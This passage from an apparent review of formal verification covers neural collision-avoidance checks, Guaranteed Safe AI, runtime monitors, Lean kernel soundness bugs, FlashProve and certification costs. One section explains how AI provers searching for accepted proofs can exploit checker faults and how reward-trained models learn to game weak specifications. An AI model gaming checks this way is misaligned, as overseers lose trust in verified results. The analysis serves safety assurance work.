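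Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks. Two properties require that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and both held for all 42 networks tested. One property failed on an input where a network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Another check ran out of time. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification had been too strict. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that rounding errors could in principle make a verdict wrong.

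The first property took about 110 hours, and four of its 45 checks never finished. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 checks of these networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses them as a benchmark to test a method that bounds how likely a network is to violate a property, which is useful when the property fails for some inputs.

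Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, so the proofs don't show whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the aircraft and an early version of the networks together. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Real conditions are harder, but a system should at least be safe under these.

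The method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before the networks receive it, so each network has a finite number of inputs to run. The checker then works backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height. It divides these into about 1.3 million groups and calculates which states could have led to each group a second earlier. It repeats this step until it finds no earlier states or reaches a normal approach from long range.

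The check usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed failures on the original networks, without the rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

The method also proved that, in a narrower domain where the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounding is safe at every permitted intruder speed. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result would be little use for most drones. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed another near collision.

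Simulation is much worse at finding these failures. With both aircraft at the same height throughout, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none. An earlier assessment of the system, which Katz and colleagues describe as exhaustive testing, used 1.5 million simulated encounters.

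A sister system gives vertical advice, such as to climb or not to descend. Teuber and colleagues checked its networks against a control envelope that other researchers had proved safe, so a pass would hold for any length of flight. They considered intruders in level flight, left out the "clear of conflict" advice, and ran a separate check for each of eight previous advisories. The networks passed in two cases, after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and failed in the other six. In one failure, the system told the aircraft to climb and then to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Even the two successful cases had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

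Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average in tests, but the checker proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The largest networks they had verified had 270 nodes, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. Bak and Tran's method works for a network of any size because it only needs to run the network, but the grid has to stay small, so the method suits a controller with five or seven numerical inputs and would not work for one that takes camera images.

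### Decisions that follow written rules

A complete check is often easy when a decision depends on explicit rules and hardly at all on physics. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested this on 832 artificial sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. In 612 of them, some input or sequence of visits violated the property. A checker built on the solver Z3 found all 612, with no false alarms, in about 3 milliseconds per set. Testing each set with a thousand random inputs missed 43 of the 612. In most of those 43, the fault appeared only after a particular sequence of visits, for example when a patient's documented need dropped out of the record before anyone had dealt with it.

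A leading language model also found all 612 violations without a false alarm, so the solver was no better at detecting faults on this benchmark. But the solver was about 2,000 times faster, and its verdicts came with proofs or with counterexamples that anyone could replay. The rule sets were small enough to establish the correct answers by running every input or exploring every reachable state, so a solver wasn't strictly necessary.

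The preprint also applies the method to a published guideline for babies aged 8 to 60 days with a fever. The 53 possible ages and 32 combinations of five yes/no findings make 1,696 cases. The solver proved that the rules never send home a baby with a high-risk finding. When the researchers left out one blood-count rule, the solver found a case in which the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old with a high count.

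The proof does not cover a language model that reads the doctor's notes and fills in the baby's age and blood count. If the model copies a number wrongly, the rules will give the correct answer for that number, which may be the wrong answer for the baby.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would extend this kind of check to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a world model that predicts what the AI system's outputs would lead to, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a reliable bound on the probability of a violation. They want a world model because the most important specifications, such as "never cause harm to a person", are about consequences. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, started a programme named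 Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by the strength of the guarantee it could support. Their scale for world models runs from having no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model formally derived from the laws of physics. The highest-graded specification encodes everything people might want, in every context.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for people, biology or an open environment such as a city street. NASA's nine-mode model missed an important vibration in a truss that engineers had built themselves, and a city is much less well understood. People also change their behaviour in response to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They think an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour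 would itself amount to a general AI. They also accept that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

They offer several replies. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

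(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over a thousand steps, the result is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to justify the value of ε, just as they would have to justify the error limit for a simulator.

Another reply is that the model can list everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can require safety in every case. This seems right, but it can make the system very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. With the brakes and half-second decisions from the earlier example, the car could go no faster than 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres an hour. If the model put no limits on what people might do, the car could not move at all.

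Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's own model might consist of network weights that nobody can audit. That model would also need to predict only the events the system was trying to bring about, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything else that could happen as well.

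Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

Some people who favour formal methods now pursue less ambitious goals. The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? was called "Progress in GSAI" until late 2025. Its writer still likes the GSAI proposal but calls it "very scifi" and prefers easier work on the security of AI systems. The writer also worries about the "world-spec gap". For example, a proof about software does not rule out attacks through physical side effects.

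Work on learned world models has not yet closed the gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory and feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems should learn models that a checker can analyse formally, but presents this as a vision for future research.

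The proposal is more persuasive for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the guarantee is an ordinary claim about software, though it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

If nobody can verify a controller in advance, it may be enough to verify a simpler program, called a monitor, that can overrule it. In the braking example, the monitor could calculate B before each half-second step and brake fully if the neural network's chosen acceleration would leave B below 0. The proof then depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the formula, so developers can use a network of any size and retrain it without redoing the proof. Teuber and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that derives the monitor's test from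 a proven control envelope.

The monitor must act while the fallback can still work. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, an alarm 30 metres from the wall comes too late, because the car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor must also allow for measurement errors. If the speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the distance by 1 metre, the car needs 53.3 metres to hold its speed safely, instead of the 50 it would need with perfect readings.

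The fallback relies on assumptions of its own. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and the stopping distance would rise to 100 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a design for a self-driving car in which monitors check for signs that the world model's assumptions are about to fail, and a backup system then takes over. The backup has fewer safety requirements to meet and relies on fewer assumptions about the surroundings. The monitor also needs some protection from the controller it supervises, because if both run on the same computer, a fault in the neural network's software could delay the braking command.

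A monitor that intervenes too readily makes the machine useless, and preventing crashes does not ensure that the car reaches its destination. Each of the six failed checks on the vertical collision-avoidance networks produced about 5,000 to 49,000 regions of unsafe inputs. Teuber and colleagues suggest using these regions to build a fallback controller that would take over whenever the aircraft entered one.

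Most importantly, a safe action must still be available. For a fixed plan this is often simple, since a monitor can check each action's preconditions just before it happens and stop the plan if one fails. The truck can wait at Calais if the ferry is not running. A clinical system can pass a case to a doctor if one is on duty. An aircraft can't stop and wait, so its fallback must be another flight path that is provably safe from the moment of the switch.

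## What can still fail after the check passes?

The proof about the car's monitor assumed that the brakes work and that nothing delays the braking command. Every passed check depends on assumptions like these, even if the specification is exactly what people wanted. They are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the pass to be reliable.

The 64-bit sensor function matched its truth model for every reading in the check, but it can still give wrong results. The solver or the program that translated the function into a formula may have a bug. The compiler may turn correct source code into wrong machine code. That machine code may call a runtime library, which handles jobs such as reserving memory, and it runs on an operating system and a processor that may not behave as their manuals describe. Another part of the program fetches the reading, and if it swaps two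 bytes, the function returns the magnitude of the wrong number.

Small doubts about each component add up. If ten components each independently have a 99% chance of containing no relevant fault, the chance that all ten are fine is about 90%. Even an assessor who fully accepts the proof should be no more than about 90% sure of the whole system.

### Fuzzing a verified library

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the compression library with a Lean proof that decompressing its output returns the original data. The blogger at kirancodes.me reports giving the library to a Claude agent for a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation in case knowing about the proofs made the agent give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known flaws in zlib, the standard C library for the same job. It found no memory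 errors in the verified code.

The 105.8 million clean fuzzing runs are impressive, but they are only indirect evidence for the theorem. A decompressor that always returned an empty string would have no memory errors either. The theorem also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas most of the fuzzers tested the code that reads files, and an attacker can send that code any file. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, gave much of the credit to Lean's type system, which rules out many of the mistakes that C allows. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure formula would support a failure probability below about 3 in 100 million. But they are far from independent, because a fuzzer makes most of its inputs by altering earlier ones.

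The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime library. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it uses 24 for its own records. It calculates the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a whole file into them. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. It does not make the theorem false, because the theorem is about mathematical functions, which have no memory to overrun, but anyone who runs the program also relies on the runtime.

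The other fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, about which nothing had been proved. The parser reads the size of the contents from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the size in the header with the real file.

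A hostile archive could also trigger the runtime fault through the same parser if its size field held the largest possible value. Checking that field would have protected lean-zip from both faults, though the runtime fault would have remained in other Lean programs. A user who hears that a ZIP library is "verified" would probably assume that the verification covers opening ZIP files.

### Where verified code meets the rest

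Studies of earlier verified systems found a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, compared how the compiled versions behaved, and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code.

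The CompCert result is stronger evidence for verification than the lean-zip result, because the same tests exposed faults in the optimisers of other compilers. Nobody seems to have run the fuzzers used on lean-zip on an unverified ZIP library written in Lean, so it is hard to say how much the proofs contributed to lean-zip's result.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep several machines working together. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions that did not hold. For example, a proof may assume that a saved file is complete when a server restarts, but a power cut can leave the file half written. The researchers then built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

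### A proved protocol and the program that runs

Sometimes the proof covers a design, and people then write the program separately. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply. A customer checks each proof with a verifier.

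The FlashProve team proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing, and that the proofs reveal nothing about the weights. But the system has three versions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*: the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs. The team does not promise that they match. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, notes that the team tested FlashProve's C++ and CUDA programs but did not prove them correct.

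FlashProve includes a slow verifier, written in Lean, that accepts only the statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof. This is useful evidence, but agreement on honest proofs mostly shows that the C++ verifier accepts valid proofs. A dangerous bug would make it accept a forged one, so the tests also need forgeries, and they can include only those that somebody thought of. A customer with a lot at stake can run the slow verifier on the same proof.

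The program that generates the proofs is not formally verified. This does not affect soundness, since a faulty proof should fail the check, but a bug in the program could leak information about the weights even if every proof passed.

### Faults in the checker

A fault in the checker can make the proof worthless. In the summer of 2026, Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Mathematicians have never found an exception, but they have not proved that none exists.

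de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the Lean developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of type definition, and the disproof used the gap. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so the same gap could have "proved" that any program meets its specification. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

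The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the week-old version had an unrelated bug, which the disproof also used. Somebody else had already reported that bug, and the newest version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

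In notes dated six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It added little risk because a hostile program able to exploit it already had simpler ways to cheat. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that appeared on screen as checked. The bug was in Lean's text-handling library, not in the kernel.

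The checker inside Linux has had many more faults. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, and a verifier first decides whether each one is safe. It runs on billions of devices. Like the analysers described earlier, it uses abstract interpretation. If x lies in the range P and y in the range Q, the verifier calculates a range R for their sum. The calculation is sound if

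x ∈ P and y ∈ Q ⇒ x + y ∈ R

Suppose x is between 0 and 10, y is between 0 and 5, and a program reads item x + y of an array whose items are numbered 0 to 14. The sum can be as high as 15, so the verifier should reject the program. If a bug in the verifier made it calculate a maximum of 14, it would accept the program, which could then read past the end of the array.

Linux Plumbers Conference's *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025) explains that fuzzers are good at finding crashes but struggle to find cases where the verifier wrongly accepts a program, which typically cause no visible failure. In Anthropic's logic-bug study of December 2026, informal correctness proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier. Help Net Security reports that Linux maintainers had patched the one the study described. The total may overstate the danger, since some verifier bugs only cause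 safe programs to be rejected.

Researchers had already proved part of this verifier sound. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab (2024) built Agni, which translates the verifier's source code into formulas for a solver and now runs as part of Linux's automatic checks. Vishwanathan et al. first found that the range calculations were unsound. However, the verifier always adjusts the ranges before using them, which prevents the bad cases. Once they accounted for this, the solver confirmed that recent versions track values soundly. Tracking values is only part of the verifier's work.

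The December study also found several dozen faults in the Rust compiler's type checking. In one case, the compiler accepted a program that used memory after releasing it, although the program was written entirely in safe Rust, the part of the language that is supposed to prevent this. Tools such as Rust-Prover rely on the compiler to enforce safe Rust's rules.

### Why an AI author changes the risk

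If a checker is sound, it doesn't matter who wrote the artefact, but real checkers have faults, so in practice it matters somewhat. De Moura explains that ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because another layer of the system would have rejected the bad definition before it reached the kernel. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof would therefore never have encountered it.

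An AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find such a fault, especially when the theorem is false, because any proof that passes must then exploit a fault somewhere. Suppose a fraction f of the submitted theorems is false. Let a be the chance that the system gets a true theorem accepted and q the chance that it gets a false one accepted. The share of accepted theorems that are false is then

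fq / (fq + (1 − f)a)

With f at 20% and a at 90%, this is about one in 3.6 million if q is one in a million, as it might be for an author who hits the fault only by accident. With the same checker, it is about 1.4% for a system that finds a way through 5% of the time.

Training that rewards accepted proofs reinforces whatever gets a proof accepted, so a model can learn to exploit flaws in the check without intending to cheat. Researchers have seen models trained this way exploit weak specifications, which are much easier to find than faults in a kernel.

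In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that an AI system might make a bad proof look believable, perhaps even by exploiting a soundness bug, but added that such tricks had been rare so far. The Collatz disproof appeared seven months later. It is only one case, and people noticed it because the result was sensational, whereas a false proof that a file parser never crashes would not attract that attention.

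AI-written proofs can also be too long for anyone to notice an odd step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he found it with Claude and published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and expressed "full confidence" the next day.

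But the same models also help people repair checkers. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and the developers fixed them all.

### Defences and their limits

The traditional defence is to keep the proof kernel small, so there is less code to get wrong. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, complains that systems like Lean put too much into theirs. He prefers an older design in which only a small, protected part of the program can create theorems, and more elaborate features are built from a few basic rules. He acknowledges that Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, has also had soundness bugs.

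A second checker gives some protection against faults in the first. Paulson is sceptical of this too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch the Collatz disproof. De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the disproof, because it needed two different bugs in two programs. He also reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found. This shows that a second checker can catch a bad proof, but Selsam was looking for faults, so it doesn't show that one has ever done so in ordinary use.

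The protection depends on how independent the checkers are. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an author searching for a proof that both checkers will accept needs only one bug in each, not the same bug in both.

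Both checkers must also be up to date. In its notes on the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) recommends upgrading both Lean and nanoda. A security advisory published by Openwall (2026) recommends that organisations using Lean for critical work recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel.

An audit of assumptions looks for weaknesses that the kernel isn't meant to catch. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* compares a submitted Lean file with the required specification and checks for extra axioms and other tricks. Such tools can't make up for a faulty kernel. The Collatz bug also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

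People still have to read the theorem statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a document, also made with Claude, that puts each statement in English beside its Lean version. The company found this much easier to review. The verification also exposed a mistake in 30 pages of mathematics, whose authors had claimed a stronger form of secrecy than their protocol provided.

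Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler, as Anthropic's library proofs did for RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, the family of processors in most laptops and servers. It covers a complete program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library built into it. Users must still trust a model of the processor, and Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

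Testing after the proof is the only one of these defences that examines the finished product. The lean-zip experiment took a weekend and found two faults that more proof-checking would not have revealed. Fonseca's results suggest concentrating such tests on the boundaries, for instance by cutting the power during a file save or supplying a header with an impossible size value.

### Properties outside the truth model

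A functional truth model usually describes only which outputs are right. Suppose a function compares a guessed password with the real one, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. It returns the right answer for every guess, so it passes the check. But it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

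A specification can rule this out by requiring that, for any guess x and any two passwords s₁ and s₂,

time(x, s₁) = time(x, s₂)

Checking for timing leaks requires comparing two runs, but the relation R applies to one run at a time, so the checker needs a different kind of proof. It also needs a model of how long each instruction takes, which caches make hard to predict. FlashProve has a similar weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team left this risk out of the prototype's scope.

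Specifications also often fail to address running out of memory or time. The crash in lean-zip's parser came from an incorrect size in the file, but a file with accurate sizes can also exhaust memory. A few megabytes of compressed zeros can expand to several gigabytes, and a decompressor that returns all of them is correct. The remedy is to specify a limit, for example that the program uses no more than 100 megabytes and rejects any file that would need more. Somebody has to choose that limit, and it will exclude some legitimate files.

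Hardware can also change a correct result. If radiation flips the top bit of a 5 stored as a 32-bit signed integer, the number becomes −2,147,483,643. A proof about the software can't prevent this, because it assumes that memory keeps what the program stores. Engineers use memory that detects and corrects single flipped bits, or run the same program on three computers and take a majority vote. Voting works better against radiation than against programming mistakes, because radiation seldom affects two separate computers in the same way at the same moment.

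## What does it cost, and what do certifiers accept?

Before AI systems could write proofs, proving a small operating-system kernel correct took about nine times as much work as building it. The kernel was seL4, with its 8,700 or so lines of C. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the team's own conservative estimates of the effort:

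| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the C code satisfies them | 11 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |

One specification describes what each operation should achieve, and the other describes how to achieve it, in enough detail to run. Connecting the two took 8 of the 11 person-years, and about 80% of that went into invariants. Connecting the second specification to the C code took the other three. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, the correctness proof has more than 20 lines for every line of C, and people wrote nearly all of them by hand.

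The seL4 kernel and its proof together cost $362 per line of C, or about $3.1 million. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software at the second-highest level of Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million. The comparison is rough because the group's figure covers development and proof but no official evaluation.

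Verification is harder to justify on cost when the alternative is ordinary software. A standard cost model predicts four person-years for a kernel of this size with no special assurance. Klein and colleagues expected that a team reusing their tools and methods could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, at $127 per line.

Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began to verify it. The proof exposed another 144, mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places someone forgot to update.

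### The cost of changing verified code

After a change, someone has to repair every part of the proof that the change affects. For seL4, a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones also took a day to write, and its proof took about a week.

Larger changes take far more work. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of design and programming, then 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof. The new features brought new invariants, and every kernel operation, old and new, had to preserve them.

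The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much work re-verification takes. The team later added "reply capabilities", which are single-use permissions to answer a message. This affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because the kernel now created and deleted permissions in situations that the old invariants had ruled out.

Verification also slowed optimisation. The verified version of the kernel's fastest message path took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no reason the faster one could not be verified, but each improvement had to be worth the effort of another proof. But they no longer had to fix bugs in the C code, and bug fixing takes up much of the maintenance budget for ordinary software.

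### What AI has changed

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives a figure for proof repair. This is a vendor's account, since Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language with contracts and a prover.

Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some SPARK code for moving data safely between areas of memory. The code had not changed since, but the newest prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete some of them. Ochem expected to spend several days finding the failed checks, giving the prover more time for them and adding assertions to guide it. An AI agent repaired the proofs in about an hour with a few hints, and most of that time was spent running the prover. The agent then reworked the proofs so that the prover needed at most 120 seconds per check instead of 600.

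This is one example, and the several days are an estimate. The case was also favourable, because the code was already correct and contained assertions that explained why. When seL4's developers added reply capabilities, some of the old invariants stopped being true, and an agent doing that work would have had to find new ones.

The first proofs took 14 days for the largest Dafny algorithm, 35 hours for VeriContest, and 11 person-years for seL4. The seL4 figure is not directly comparable with the other two because the Dafny and VeriContest programs each run by themselves, whereas every operation in a kernel has to preserve invariants that the other operations depend on.

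Proof length used to be a reasonable guide to cost because a person wrote each line, but it no longer is. Anthropic's library proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point, more than the 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications that seL4 had by 2014.

As proofs take less effort, the rest of the work makes up a larger share of the total. If AI agents had cut the 11 person-years for seL4's proof to one, and the tools had already been available, the whole project would have taken 3.7 person-years, slightly less than the estimate for an unverified kernel. Writing the kernel and the specifications would have been nearly three-quarters of the work.

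How much effort a specification takes depends on whether later corrections are counted. Tolmach and Klaus describe seL4's specification as years of expert work, but Klein and colleagues put the first versions at about seven person-months. The proof then led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs. The effort behind those changes was presumably counted as proof work, so both descriptions may be fair. A quick first draft from an AI system may therefore save less effort than it seems to.

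The cost of human review is harder to estimate, and Ochem gives no figure for it. SPARK keeps contracts in the source code, so an agent that repairs a proof could also weaken a contract or add an assumption that the prover accepts without proof. After a repair, a reviewer mainly needs to check that the agent has done neither, and can do so quickly by comparing the old and new files. For new software, the reviewer has to understand the whole specification.

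Some teams may decide that a complete proof isn't worth the money. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of an Anthropic toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors between parallel tasks. This is a very good result for so little effort, though it doesn't establish that the rest of the toolkit is correct. The team could also reuse the formal models in later tests.

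### Which aircraft tests can a proof replace?

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives that developers must meet with evidence. Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Certifiers do not ask for a measured failure rate, since nobody can run billions of hours of tests. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, lists DO-178C along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, and DO-330, which covers software tools.

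The objectives cover each stage of the software, from its requirements through the design and source code to the executable machine code that runs on the aircraft. Developers must show that each stage complies with the one before. DO-333, published in 2011, allows them to do much of this by proof without first justifying proof as an unusual alternative to testing.

| What developers must show | Can a proof show it? |
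|---|---|
| The design complies with the requirements | Yes, if both are in a formal notation |
| The source code complies with the design | Yes |
| The source code has no run-time errors, such as overflow | Yes |
| The executable code complies with the requirements | Partly, and a proof about source code also needs evidence about the compiler |
| The executable code works with the aircraft's computer | No, this requires tests on the hardware |

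The fourth row matters most for cost, because it covers many of the tests that developers would like to avoid. A proof that the source code is correct can replace some of these tests if the developers also show that compilation preserves the proven property. They can instead prove properties of the executable code itself. For seL4, the proof that the machine code matches the C code took another two person-years.

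A proof about executable code has to meet the same objectives as the tests it replaces, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). It also has to meet objective FM-10, which requires evidence that the formal method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate.

DO-178C has a short section on exhaustive input testing, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists among the alternative methods in its *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). A developer may propose it for a component simple and isolated enough to have a bounded set of valid inputs and outputs. The 32-bit sensor function would be a good candidate, since running it on all 4.3 billion readings takes at most an hour or so. The developer would also have to show that only the reading affects the result, because with a hidden setting such as RLibm's rounding mode,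 testing every reading would not be exhaustive.

### Can the AI generator stay untrusted?

An AI system that writes flight software is a software tool, and DO-178C requires developers to "qualify" some tools by producing evidence that they are dependable. At the strictest level, the tool itself needs requirements, a design and tests, with rigour approaching that of Level A software. Qualification would be a serious obstacle for a language model because nobody can write down the requirements that each of its billions of weights implements.

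A tool needs qualification only when developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and do not verify its output as the standard specifies. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives customers much the same rule. *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs*, from Semiconductor Engineering, describes the rule for airborne hardware. If another part of the process verifies the tool's output, the team documents this and the qualification process ends.

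So an AI generator could in principle remain unqualified, however unreliable it is, if a checker verifies everything it writes. For Level A software, an unchecked code generator would need the strictest of DO-330's five qualification levels, because its errors could enter the aircraft's software directly. A checker can only fail to detect an error, so it needs the fourth or fifth level, the two least strict.

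The choice between those two depends on how developers use the result. In AdaCore's example, the lowest level is enough for a program that checks source code against a coding standard, if the developers claim credit only for that objective. A checker needs the higher level if developers use its result to skip other work, for instance by proving source code correct and then dropping tests of the executable code.

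The argument fits the wording of the rule, but only if the developers verify the generator's output in full. A proof that S(x) satisfies R(x, S(x)) covers only some of the objectives. If the developers skipped the rest because the AI system "usually gets it right", they would be relying on the generator, and it would then need qualification.

Some rules for code generators also apply whether or not the generator is qualified. The FAA guide tells certification engineers to check the project's plans for constraints on the generator's use, and to look for an analysis of known tool problems. It warns that a different generator, or different options, may change the code. This warning covers replacing one language model with another. The simplest way to limit the problem is to store the generated file and check it like any other source code, so that a new model has no effect until somebody generates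 a new file.

### Qualifying the checker

Much of the assurance now depends on the checker, but formal tools have rarely gone through qualification. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study the agency commissioned for this reason. From 2014 to 2016, it simulated the qualification process for two such tools, a model checker for Java and an abstract interpretation tool.

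At DO-330's lowest level, users test the checker against a description of what it should do, without examining how its developers built it. Such tests would probably miss a bug like the one that let Lean accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. DO-333 separately requires a justification that the method is sound, but a sound method can still be implemented incorrectly.

Certificates may make qualification easier. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, investigated having a model checker produce a proof, or certificate, that a separate program checks. The developers would qualify only that program, not the model checker. This applies the argument about the AI generator to the model checker itself.

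### Work that remains after the proof

Traceability links each requirement to the design and code that implement it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A correctness proof doesn't supply these links. Suppose an AI system added a few lines to the sensor function to copy each reading to an unused area of memory. The function could still return T(x) for every reading, but the extra lines would trace to no requirement, and they might cause problems if another program later used that memory.

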